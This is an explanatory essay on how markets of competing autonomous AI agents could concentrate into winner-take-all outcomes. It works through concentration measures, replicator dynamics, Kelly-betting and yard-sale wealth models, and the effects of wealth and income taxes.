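# Preventing winner-take-all concentration among competing autonomous AI agents

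## What concentration among AI agents means and how it is measured

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents already write code, buy goods and trade, and some compete with one another for paid work. Economists call a market concentrated when a few competitors hold most of it. The extreme case is a winner-take-all outcome, in which one competitor wins nearly the whole market even if it is only slightly more capable than the others.

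*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a freelance platform where clients post jobs with budgets and agents bid a price for them. The platform ranks the bids by price and by each agent's public rating, because nobody can observe an agent's true skill in advance. Good work raises an agent's rating, and a higher rating wins it more work. Real platforms of this kind, including ClawGig, Dotblack and Clawlancer, appeared in early 2026. New agents can join cheaply and the sites verify little, so a client can hardly tell a capable agent from a poor one until it has a history of completed jobs.

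Each agent has an owner, the person or firm that runs it and keeps what it earns. One owner may run many agents. A provider supplies the model or product on which agents run. Capability here means how well an agent performs on whatever the market rewards, such as quality, speed, forecasting or bargaining.

Work can concentrate more among AI agents than among human freelancers because an owner can copy a good agent and put the copies to work on many jobs at once. A good human translator runs out of hours, and the clients who cannot get her go to someone else. Chiu and colleagues compare this with the difference between software and cars. A software company can reproduce its product for almost nothing, and many kinds of software have only a few dominant companies, while makers of physical goods have less scope for monopoly. The comparison fails if a capacity limit (a ceiling on the work one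 agent or supplier can take on in a period) sends the excess work to rivals.

Firms can also grow by adding workers, but coordination gets harder as they do. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put this into a small model. Let *c* stand for how well the members of a firm work together. In their worked example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of

1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

With *c* at 0.75, their figure for ordinary human workers, the best firm size is six. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Copies of one model might reach a *c* above 1, because they share the same knowledge and can hand over their complete working state, but it isn't clear that they have yet. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which adding agents cut performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. They present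 the giant AI firm as a result of their assumptions, not as a forecast.

### The loop from capability to wealth and back

The remaining difference between agents and people is what their earnings can buy. An agent's owner can spend its earnings on computing power to run more copies, use a stronger model or let the agent reason longer on each job, whereas a freelancer who doubles her income can't copy herself or buy a better brain. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that this could create a feedback loop in which economic advantage lets owners buy more capable agents, which earn more income to spend on further capability. Because agents can make so many deals, the resulting advantage might be larger than any a well-advised person has in today's markets.

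This is a hypothesis. As evidence, Tomašev and colleagues offer the finding that more capable agents get better deals in negotiation experiments. This supports the step from capability to income, but not the other steps.

Suppose that an agent 1 percent more capable than its rival earns *a* percent more, that both owners spend all their income on computing power, and that 1 percent more computing power yields *b* percent more capability in the next round. A lead of 1 percent then becomes a lead of *a* × *b* percent, so leads compound if the product is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If *b* is 0.3, for example, a 1 percent lead shrinks to 0.6 percent when *a* is 2 and grows to 1.5 percent when *a* is 5. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out everything else that affects capability. But it shows that people who expect winner-take-all markets have to believe that small differences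 in capability bring large differences in income, that extra computing power keeps producing large gains in capability, or both.

There are reasons to doubt each. Imas and colleagues point out that human expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, and that AI expertise loses this premium when anyone can copy it for the price of computing power. If a rival can rent the same model next week, *a* may be small. But a client who needs one translation hires one translator, so a slightly better bid may win the whole job, which pushes *a* up. A standard way to model such selection is with replicator dynamics, borrowed from biology, in which a competitor's share grows while its fitness exceeds the market average.

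The same kind of loop can form around things other than money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this "substrate capture". The substrate is whatever the agents share, such as marketplaces, tool directories, rating systems and common ways of dealing with one another. A subset of agents gains outsized influence over it, and that influence then protects their position. Ratings are the clearest example. Agents with good ratings attract more work, which brings them more ratings, so their lead becomes harder to overturn regardless of the quality of their work. The report notes that nobody has yet seen agents capture shared infrastructure at scale.

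The leading agent in a concentrated market is not necessarily the best one. It may lead because of early luck, because buyers all run on the same model and share its preferences, or because the platform favours its own agents. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

Nor does the owner's advantage have to lie in a better agent. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways in which access to agents can be unequal:

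- *Availability* is whether someone can use an agent at all, given the law, the infrastructure, the price and their own skills.
- *Quality* covers the agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and behavioural tendencies.
- *Quantity* is how many agents someone can run.

Having more agents can partly make up for having weaker ones. Several modest agents sometimes outperform one stronger agent, particularly if they use different models or tools, but near-identical copies soon duplicate one another's work, and the returns from adding more can fall sharply. This directly affects *b* in the arithmetic above. Sharp and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that competition will widen, because start-ups could do work that once took a large staff if capable agents become widely available and keep getting cheaper to run.

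### Three measures

Suppose five agents on the freelance platform complete 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 jobs in a week. Each agent's share is the number of jobs it completed divided by the total of 100.

The top-*k* share is the combined share of the *k* largest competitors. Here the top-1 share is 40 percent and the top-3 share is 80 percent. This measure is easy to understand, but it does not show how the combined share is split among those competitors.

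The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, squares every percentage share and adds the squares:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650.

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The index runs from near 0, with many tiny competitors, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal competitors that would produce the same score, in this case 3.8. Some papers write shares as fractions, so a monopoly scores 1.

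The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all competitors hold equal shares to nearly 1 when one holds everything. The calculation ranks the *n* competitors from smallest to largest share, multiplies each share by its rank, and adds up the products. With shares as fractions of the total, the Gini is 2/*n* times that sum, minus (*n* + 1)/*n*. For the five agents, the sum is 3.75, so the Gini is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.30.

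These measures can give different results because they measure different things. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of which brands language models recommend, gives the example of ten competitors, where one has 70 percent of the market and the other nine split the rest equally. The Gini is 0.60 and the HHI is 5,000. If four competitors instead have 25 percent each and six have nothing, the Gini is still 0.60, but the HHI is only 2,500. The Gini alone is therefore not enough to detect a single winner, since it can be the same for a market with one dominant seller and a market with four equal ones.

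The HHI also depends on the period it covers. If a different one of the five agents won every job on each of five days, the HHI would be 10,000 for each day but 2,000 for the whole period, because no agent's lead would last more than a day.

### Agents, owners and providers

The larger difficulty is deciding who counts as a competitor. For example, a platform could have 1,000 agents that win equal amounts of work, but ten owners run 100 agents each, and all the agents run on one provider's model.

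| What one counts | Number | Top-3 share | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 0.3% | 10 | 0 |
| Owners | 10 | 30% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Providers | 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

The same market can be classed as almost perfectly dispersed, moderately spread or a monopoly. The Gini coefficient is the same in all three cases because it measures only inequality among those listed, not how many there are.

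In practice, AI agents can far outnumber their owners. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz got into its database and found about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Registration had no rate limit, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple script. Moltbook is not a market, and the average doesn't show how unevenly the agents were distributed, but a regulator who treated each account as a separate owner would have greatly overestimated the number of owners.

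Counting providers can also mislead, because ten rival products may rest on a single model. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that adapt someone else's, such as Harvey and Sierra. If selling agents successfully requires owning the model, they expect the market for agents to become about as concentrated as the market for models, where only a handful of companies can afford to train at the frontier.

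Even after the competitors are defined, measured concentration depends on which quantity is counted. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) describes a small live economy of agents in which a single snapshot gave a Gini coefficient of 0.745 for the nodes that participants held and 0.582 for a second quantity, which taxes and refunds even out. The first estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.84. In a later snapshot, the four largest participants held 49.4 percent when 22 seats were counted separately and 56.7 percent when some of them were merged. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market where language models choose the carriers. The three most popular carriers received 46 percent of shippers' first choices but 39 percent of all loads offered, including offers made after a refusal. Completed loads also depend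 on capacity limits, so they reflect buyers' preferences less directly than first choices do.

### Harms, rewards and brakes

The level at which to measure concentration depends on the harm. For high prices, ownership matters most, since a thousand agents with one owner have no reason to undercut one another. Dependence arises further up the supply chain. An owner who rents a model, for example, may have little say over when it changes or whether access continues. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which traced links among thousands of organisations, argues that those who control scarce inputs such as computing power, data and models can set the terms of access and limit entry.

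The risk of common failure also depends on how many agents share a model. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so errors no longer cancel out across the economy. Having ten thousand different owners does little to reduce this risk if all their agents misread the same contract in the same way. Political power is harder to tie to a single market. Sharp and colleagues worry about wealthy actors using large numbers of agents to run influence campaigns or flood public consultations, which could be funded with money from anywhere.

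Despite these harms, some concentration is the reward for doing better work. Tomašev and colleagues themselves want agents that contribute more to earn more, because this gives their makers a reason to improve them and encourages agents to specialise. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily hurt consumers. A high HHI is therefore a reason to examine how the leader gained its share and whether rivals can still enter.

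A brake is any rule meant to slow, stop or reverse concentration. Three kinds have a long enough record to examine. Antitrust law lets authorities block mergers, forbid conduct that shuts out rivals and, rarely, break up a company. Progressive redistribution takes a larger fraction from those who hold or earn more and gives the proceeds to the rest. A share cap bars any competitor from holding more than a set fraction of a market.

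Each of these interventions lowers the quality of work clients receive when the leader really is better. If the best agent gets 95% of jobs right and its rivals get 80%, a cap that moves half of its customers to the rivals lowers the average success rate among its original customers from 95% to 87.5%. If the lead comes from accumulated ratings and the rivals are just as good, the same cap doesn't lower quality. Reid and colleagues expect correction to be most feasible for resources that the platform already records, such as reputation scores, and much harder for prices, which no single operator controls.

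## Models in which the more capable agent gains share

Replicator dynamics follow from simple arithmetic about growth. An agent's share *s*, here of sales, is a fraction, and a fraction grows at the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. A share therefore rises when the agent's sales grow faster than the market's. The market grows at the average of all the agents' growth rates, weighted by share, because an agent with 40 percent of sales moves the total four times as much as one with 10 percent. If *g*ᵢ is the growth rate of agent *i*, which the literature calls its fitness, and *ḡ* is the weighted average, then

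d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ × (*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*).

The average growth rate rises as faster-growing agents gain share. An agent that starts above the average can therefore fall below it and begin to lose share, even if its own growth rate has not dropped.

The average cancels out in a comparison of two agents. The log of the ratio of their shares changes at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness:

d/d*t* ln(*s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ) = *g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ.

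If that difference stays constant, the log of the ratio rises in a straight line and the ratio itself grows like compound interest.

Suppose 100 agents each hold 1 percent of a market, and one agent's growth rate exceeds that of the other 99 by 0.05 per period. The ratio of its share to the others' combined share starts at 1 to 99. That ratio must grow 99-fold for the agent to reach 50 percent of the market, which takes ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 periods. Growing from 50 to 99 percent requires another 99-fold increase, which takes about 92 more periods.

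| Periods | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 46 | 9% | 170 |
| 92 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 138 | 91% | 8,300 |
| 184 | 99% | 9,800 |

After 46 periods the market still looks dispersed, although the leader is already halfway through the time it needs to reach a 50% share. Cutting the advantage to 0.025 doubles the time to reach any given share but doesn't change the final outcome. A fixed difference in growth rates is enough to concentrate the market. The advantage doesn't have to compound, as it does when capability raises income and income raises capability.

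Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, derive the growth rates from costs. Every firm sells at the same price *p*, has its own unit cost *C*ᵢ, and invests a fraction *λ* of its profit per unit in new capacity, so it grows at the rate *λ*(*p* − *C*ᵢ). The price is the same for everyone and drops out:

d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *λ* × *s*ᵢ × (average cost − *C*ᵢ).

If all the owners reinvest half their profits, an agent that does each one-dollar job for 10 cents less than its rivals has the 0.05 advantage used in the example. If the owners paid themselves all the profits, *λ* would be zero and market shares would not change, however large the gap in capability. The equation also implies that average cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance of costs across the market. Selection is therefore fastest when competitors' costs differ widely, and it stops when the remaining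 competitors have the same costs.

### The betting version

Agents that trade or bet can reach the same result without investing in capacity. Staking everything on each favourable bet maximises expected profit, but one loss wipes out the bettor. Staking a small fixed sum avoids ruin but gives up compound growth. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule between these two, under which the bettor stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a contract costs *m* and pays 1 when an event happens, a bettor who thinks the event has probability *p*, with *p* above *m*, should stake (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of its wealth.

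*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which everyone bets by the Kelly rule. The price settles at the average of the bettors' forecasts, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by its forecast divided by the price. This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, with a bettor's share of wealth in place of the probability that its forecast is the right one.

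Take two agents with equal wealth, one forecasting 0.6 and the other 0.5, when the true chance is 0.6. Each time the event happens, the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each time it doesn't, the ratio falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The log of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201

per bet, and a 99-to-1 split takes ln 99 / 0.0201, or about 228 bets.

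This is an average, and luck can obscure it over many bets. The worse forecaster is still ahead in about 18 percent of cases after 100 bets, and in about 6 percent after 228. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors, each with a fixed, randomly chosen forecast of an event whose true chance was one half. The event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, after which the richest bettors were those who had forecast about two-thirds. Smaller differences in accuracy take far longer to show. If the rival forecasts 0.59 instead of 0.5, the 99-to-1 split takes about 22,000 bets, which trading software can make but most people can't.

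*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a much more general version of the result for complete markets, in which traders can buy a contract on every possible outcome. In these markets, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on how accurate its beliefs are and how heavily it weighs future consumption against present consumption (its patience). Its attitude to risk makes no difference.

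A more patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index equal to the log of its discount factor minus a measure of its forecasting error. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. With the simplest preferences, the discount factor is the fraction of wealth that a trader keeps invested each round. In the example above, the better forecaster's edge is 0.0201 per bet. If its owner withdraws 5 percent of its wealth each round while the rival's owner withdraws 2 percent, the rival gains ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.0311 per round from saving more. This gain exceeds the better forecaster's edge, so the worse forecaster eventually holds all the wealth.

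The theorem has other limits:

- The winner only has to be less wrong than the others. If nobody's forecast is right, prices settle at the best wrong one.
- Traders can tie. Two that are equally wrong in opposite directions can take turns holding nearly everything, and neither wins for good.
- The economy's total resources have to stay within bounds. If they grow too fast, the result may fail.
- The market has to be complete. If it isn't, an over-optimistic trader can come to dominate simply because it saves too much.

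The last of these matters most for AI agents, because nobody can buy a contract on every event that affects a freelance platform. The economist Tarek Coury and a co-author show that traders with a range of beliefs survive in incomplete markets, including some whose beliefs are permanently wrong, whatever their discount factors.

How agents bet also affects how fast wealth concentrates. Many human investors stake only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is the same as moving one's forecast part of the way towards the market price and then betting the full Kelly amount. When their simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth after 150 rounds was much more evenly spread than under the full rule. A more even spread may also help the market's accuracy. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that when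 only the most accurate agent survives, the market loses the accuracy that comes from averaging opposite errors. In Massari's model, the market can keep this benefit when some agents rely on the market consensus.

### When the advantage does not last

Both versions assume that the better agent keeps its advantage forever. If rivals instead copy the leader of the 100-agent market and halve the gap every 10 periods, the advantage adds up to only 0.72 over all time. The ratio of the leader's share to everyone else's combined share roughly doubles, and the leader stops at 2 percent of the market. For the leader to approach half the market, the gap would have to take about 64 periods to halve.

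Imitation doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to innovate. In *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025), firms choose whether to innovate, and the population always settles into the same stable mix of innovators and non-innovators. A more valuable market supports more innovators. The model tracks the proportion of firms using each strategy, not their sales, so it shows that both types can coexist but doesn't predict how large any one firm becomes.

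Progress that all firms share also narrows the cost gap between them. In one of their simulations, Cantner and colleagues let every firm's costs fall by the same percentage each period. A firm with 10 percent lower costs keeps that percentage advantage, but the difference in money shrinks as costs fall, and growth in their equation depends on the difference in money. Under this rule, more than one competitor could stay in the market.

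### When size changes the advantage

So far an agent's fitness has not depended on its size. Consider two agents, and let the better one's growth advantage be

0.05 + *k* × (its own share − its rival's share).

If *k* is negative, size hinders an agent, for example because of capacity limits or growing coordination problems. If *k* is positive, size helps, for example because more jobs bring more ratings.

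| *k* | Where the market ends |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | The better agent has 55%, its rival 45% |
| −0.1 | The better agent has 75%, its rival 25% |
| −0.04 | The better agent has everything |
| 0 | The better agent has everything |
| 0.1 | The better agent has everything if it starts above 25%; below that, its rival does |

Diminishing returns protect the weaker agent only if they cancel the leader's whole advantage once the leader is very large. At *k* = −0.04, they only slow the leader down. Among human firms, Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, judges the evidence for diminishing returns relatively weak. Large organisations have trouble communicating, but they can reuse knowledge at little cost, and Fontanelli thinks it very unlikely that the communication problems outweigh the benefits of reuse. AI agents can reuse knowledge even more cheaply, which is a reason to expect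 *k* to be close to zero or positive unless computing power runs short.

With increasing returns, the more capable agent can lose. In the last row of the table, a more capable agent that enters with 20 percent of the market loses share and eventually disappears.

Size can also affect how fast an agent improves. Mazzucato's *A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability* simulates firms whose market share changes the rate at which their costs fall. Shares settle into a stable division when size simply raises costs, but become turbulent when larger firms improve more slowly. A small firm improves quickly and gains on the leader, but its improvement slows as it grows, and smaller firms can then gain on it. Combining this effect with its opposite produced alternating periods of stable and unstable shares, which Mazzucato compared with the histories of real industries.

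A market whose leader changes often can still be heading for monopoly, so this turbulence is not a reliable sign that size is a handicap. Cantner and colleagues found turbulence in the early stages of their simulations under every kind of returns once firms could change suppliers, but in most of those runs a dominant chain of firms soon emerged and the turbulence ended.

### Niches and local competition

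The equation also assumes that all agents compete in a single market. If buyers of translation and buyers of bookkeeping want different skills, each market can have its own winner. Ten equally large niches with ten different monopolists have a combined HHI of 1,000, but each buyer still faces a monopoly. A general-purpose model could let one owner compete in all ten niches, removing the protection that specialization gives against a single overall winner. Experiments could help determine whether specialists survive.

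*Evolutionary Learning in Industrial Dynamics*, by Mayerhoffer and Schulz, gives a reason to doubt that more competition within each niche would remedy concentration. It simulates firms that improve by random amounts and gain or lose share through replicator dynamics. Firms that become too small leave, and newcomers replace them. The simulations vary the number of direct competitors each firm has. A newcomer starts with the average productivity of its direct competitors, weighted toward the locally powerful ones.

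Concentration was highest when every firm competed directly with every other firm, and lowest when firms competed directly with many others but not all. When everyone competes with everyone, all newcomers start out equally productive, so the most successful firms pull ahead. When firms compete with only some of the others, a few newcomers enter among exceptionally productive firms, so they start near the top and challenge the leaders. Mayerhoffer and Schulz conclude that there is a trade-off between equal opportunity for newcomers and low concentration.

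This result depends heavily on the rule for newcomers. If a new agent could rent the leader's model on its first day, every newcomer would start near the top, which would largely remove the reason for the result. The simulation also omits takeovers and deliberate attempts to keep rivals out, so all its concentration comes from differences in productivity.

Fontanelli describes two ways economists interpret market concentration. In models with perfectly rational firms, high fixed costs keep competitors away, so high concentration indicates weak competition. In evolutionary models, including those based on replicator dynamics, concentration can result from stronger competition, because customers move more readily to whoever is ahead. A policy that makes prices easier to compare could therefore reduce concentration in one market and increase it in another.

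### Evidence from human firms

Economists have two main ways of testing whether better firms gain share. They can divide an industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from firms improving and the part that comes from sales or jobs moving to more productive firms. Or they can check directly whether more productive firms grow faster.

Selection plays a modest role in productivity growth when measured by the first method. In Austrian manufacturing from 2002 to 2007, improvements inside firms accounted for 63.7 percent of productivity growth and shifts between firms in the same industry for 20.5 percent, according to figures in Hölzl (2012), *Mobility Barriers and the Speed of Market Selection*. Most of the rest came from shifts between industries. Fontanelli finds the same pattern across the wider literature, along with large productivity gaps between firms in the same market that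 persist for years. The replicator equation implies that such gaps close as the weaker firms shrink.

Direct tests of whether more productive firms gain share have had mixed results. Cantner and colleagues review a study that found a weak tendency of this kind in German manufacturing from 1981 to 1998, and a later study that couldn't confirm it. Research on Italian steelmakers found no convincing evidence. *Market Selection in Global Value Chains* (Mundt, Cantner and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of France, Germany, Britain and the United States in which productivity explained 14 to 19 percent of the variation in firms' sales growth.

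Part of the problem may be measurement. An industry contains many separate markets, most firms sell several products, and low production cost is only one reason customers buy. The clearest support for the model in Cantner and colleagues' review comes from a study of one narrow market, compact cars in Germany, that measured fitness by quality relative to price. It found that market share moved towards cars that offered more quality for their price. This suggests that the model does better when researchers measure what buyers care about, though the study covers only one market.

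The length of time studied also matters. If a firm starts with 1 percent of a market and grows 5 percent a year faster than its rivals, it will have 1.3 percent after five years and half the market after 92 years. In most studies, the five-year gain would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Selection is also slower where leaving a market is expensive. Hölzl extends the replicator model to include sunk costs, which a firm can't recover by closing. A factory owner who has already paid for machines nobody will buy keeps producing at a loss as long as the loss is smaller than the cost of closing. Weak firms therefore keep customers who would otherwise go to better firms, and the better firms grow more slowly.

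Hölzl tested this on 38 Austrian industries by counting firms whose workforce grew or shrank by less than 5 percent a year. The estimated share of these stable firms was 12.5 percent in industries that use relatively little capital and 18.7 percent in those that use a lot. It was 22 percent where few workers changed jobs and about 10 percent where many did. Hölzl takes this as a sign that know-how tied to experienced staff also slows selection. These results fit the model, but they don't prove that the barriers are the cause, because industries differ in many other ways.

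### Reversals in value chains

Selection can also favour a less capable firm when several firms make a product together. Cantner and colleagues use the term value chain for a series of firms in which each supplies the next. Customers see only the final price, so the chain with the lowest total cost wins, and all its members grow together, including any that are less capable than their rivals in other chains.

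A more expensive model can gain share if the company that builds agents on it adds little to the cost. For example, if a model costs 5 per job and the agent company adds 2, the total is 7. That chain wins against one in which the model and the agent company each cost 4, for a total of 8. Cantner and colleagues found reversals of this kind in simulations where firms of different quality were matched at random. When the best firms at every stage worked together, share moved to the better firm at each stage, as the simple model predicts.

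The reversals depend on how hard it is to change partners. When switching was easy, strong firms could leave weak partners, and competition returned to the earlier stages of the chain. Few firms moved when a switch had to bring a 50 percent improvement to be worthwhile, and most progress then came from within firms.

Mundt and colleagues looked for the effect in trade data for 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. They compared the productivity of each national industry with that of its whole supply chain. Supply-chain productivity better explained which industries' sales to final consumers grew. This supports the idea that earlier tests missed some selection by treating firms in isolation. But the competitors in the data are whole industries, such as Spanish pharmaceuticals, so the evidence is indirect for firms and even more indirect for AI agents.

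### Frictions that AI agents remove and keep

Much of what slows selection among human firms would matter less for AI agents. Copies keep the original's know-how, so an owner can expand without hiring and training people. Owners who rent their models and computing power have little sunk cost, so they can close a failing agent at once. Buyers may use their own agents to compare every offer. An agent's advantage could also be 5 percent a week instead of 5 percent a year, in which case it would go from 1 percent to half the market in 21 months.

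Other frictions remain. A buyer who has connected an agent to its files, accounts and internal systems can't replace it without extra work or expense. Ratings still favour the agents that entered the market first. An agent can use its profits to grow only if computing power is for sale. Its success also still depends on the provider of its model, so reversals of the kind that Cantner and colleagues describe are quite likely.

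Providers resemble Hölzl's factory owners. A company can't recover the money it spent training a model by withdrawing the model, so it has reason to keep selling even an inferior one as long as the price covers the cost of running it. Selection among providers may therefore be slower than selection among the agents built on their models.

Faster competition doesn't by itself give a leader a larger final share, because imitation can speed up too. If a leader starts with 1 percent of the market and gains 5 percent a week on its rivals, but they halve the gap every 10 weeks, its share stops growing at 2 percent, just as it did when the periods were years. In this model, the outcome depends on the weekly advantage multiplied by the number of weeks rivals need to halve it, which here is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. The same leader can reach half the market only if the product is above 3.2. The product stays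 low when rivals can rent the same AI model. Exclusive data, privileged access to a platform or an AI model that nobody else can use would raise it.

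## Models of chance, taxes and caps

An agent can also end up with nearly everything without being better than its rivals. The simplest demonstration is the yard-sale model, which physicists have used since 2002 to study inequality. It describes a toy economy of identical agents that trade in pairs. One partner always pays slightly too much or too little, so every trade moves some wealth from one to the other. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, set out the rules:

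1. Pick two agents at random.
2. Stake a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth.
3. Flip a fair coin. The winner takes the stake from the loser.
4. Repeat with another random pair.

Suppose two agents have 50 each and the stake is 20 percent of the poorer agent's wealth. The first flip moves 10 and leaves them with 60 and 40. The next stake is 20 percent of 40, or 8, so if the poorer agent wins, it has 48, less than the 50 it started with. A loss and a win multiply its wealth by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. As long as it remains the poorer agent, it typically loses about 2 percent per trade, although every flip is fair. Its expected wealth stays the same only because a rare long winning streak would bring in a great deal, and most agents never have one.

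Börgers and Greengard prove that, however many agents there are at the start, one eventually holds everything, which is called wealth condensation. Their proof uses the sum of squared shares, which is the HHI with shares as fractions. When the coin is fair, a trade that stakes a fraction *w* of all wealth raises the HHI by at least 2*w*² on average. In the example, the first flip raises it from 0.50 to 0.52, whoever wins. The HHI can't exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Every pair keeps meeting and always stakes a fraction of the poorer partner's wealth, so the stakes can vanish only if every agent except one runs out of wealth.

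An agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, and staking smaller fractions does not change that chance. Equal capability therefore does not guarantee equal shares, and a regulator who finds one agent with 90 percent of the wealth can't infer that it is more capable than the rest.

The result depends on the size of the stake. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) compares the yard-sale rule with one under which the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth. The richer agent then risks more than the poorer one, which pulls the two back towards equality. Under the yard-sale rule, wealth can condense even if the coin favours the poorer agent. With stakes of 20 percent, Wagner's formula implies that the poorer agent must win more than 55 percent of trades to prevent condensation.

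The model also assumes that total wealth is constant, that no agents enter or leave, and that agents never refuse a trade or learn to avoid bad partners. Wagner objects that real pricing mistakes are usually small compared with a trader's wealth and that people tend to return to the same partners. Small mistakes slow condensation greatly. With stakes of 1 percent, the poorer agent typically needs about 14,000 trades to lose half its wealth. A person might never make that many trades, but an AI agent making 100 a day would do so in under five months.

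### When everyone uses the same AI

There is an argument that a single conglomerate would end up owning everything even if everyone with money gave it to the same powerful AI and asked for the highest possible return. Some copies of the AI would happen to choose better investments at the start. They would put their profits into the next-best markets, where they would outspend or buy existing companies. A human-run company would eventually become too large to manage, but an AI could copy itself to run each new business. The people whose agents were lucky early on would end up with most of the shares.

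The closest formal version is a random growth model that Wagner describes. Investors with equal talent start with equal capital and never trade with one another. In each period, everyone's return comes from the same bell curve, independently of past returns. If the standard deviation is 20 percent, Wagner's formula gives the following shares for the richest 1 percent of investors:

| Periods | Share of the richest 1% |
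|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 400 | 95% |

The average return does not affect how wealth concentrates, so the process is the same whether the economy is growing or shrinking. Doubling the standard deviation of returns produces the same concentration in a quarter of the time.

This supports the claim that luck alone can make equally capable investors very unequal, but only if their luck differs. If all the copies reason alike and make the same investments, they earn the same returns and their shares don't change. The argument also depends on an early lead making later success more likely, which isn't the case in the random growth model. There, last period's winner has the same prospects as everyone else and stays ahead only because no mechanism shrinks its lead.

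Owners can also protect themselves by investing in all the agents in proportion to their size, which earns them the market's average return and keeps their share of total wealth constant. If each agent's returns have a standard deviation of 20 percent per period, the typical owner who relies on a single agent falls behind that average by about 2 percent per period. If everyone diversified this way, one conglomerate could take over every market without changing the distribution of wealth among people. But it would still be a monopoly, and its small shareholders would have little say in how it behaved.

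### Taxes on wealth

A flat wealth tax prevents complete condensation if the proceeds are shared equally. Suppose that after every trade the government takes a fraction *t* of each agent's wealth and divides the money equally among all *N* agents. Every agent then holds at least *t*/*N* of all wealth. Börgers and Greengard point out that any tax rate above zero therefore prevents one agent from owning everything.

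That is a weak guarantee. With a 1 percent tax and 1,000 agents, it excludes only shares above about 99 percent. The level of inequality depends on how much the tax redistributes for each trade. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, solved the model numerically and fitted a formula to the long-run Gini coefficient. For stakes of 10 percent, it gives:

| Wealth tax per trade | Long-run Gini |
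|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 0.87 |

An annual tax of 1 percent is only 0.01 percent per trade for agents that trade 100 times a year. A rate that keeps wealth fairly even among slow traders could therefore have little effect among fast ones. But if the stakes are a tenth as large, a tax a hundredth as high gives the same Gini.

These figures also assume a fair coin. A rich owner might be able to pay for a stronger model or better information and so win more often. Boghosian and colleagues let the richer agent's chance of winning rise with the difference in wealth. In a large population, the outcome then depends on the strength of that advantage relative to the tax. If the tax is stronger, no single agent keeps a substantial share. If the advantage is stronger, the richest agent's share of all wealth is

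1 − tax/advantage.

A tax half as strong as the advantage thus leaves one agent with half of everything. The other agents keep something, as the guarantee requires, but one agent can still hold a near-monopoly if the tax is low. Simulation results came closer to this formula as the number of agents grew from 64 to 512.

### Taxes on gains

An income tax falls on what an agent has gained since the last collection, not on what it owns. Wagner considers a version that also refunds the same fraction of any loss. In the yard-sale model, one agent's gain is always another's loss, so this tax raises no net revenue and only makes the stakes smaller. A 50 percent rate cuts stakes of 25 percent to 12.5 percent. Wealth still condenses, but takes about four times as long.

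A more realistic income tax gives no refunds for losses and divides its revenue among the agents. With two agents, this again has the same effect as reducing the stakes. If the rate is 30 percent and they split the revenue equally, the winner keeps 85 percent of the stake and the loser gets 15 percent back.

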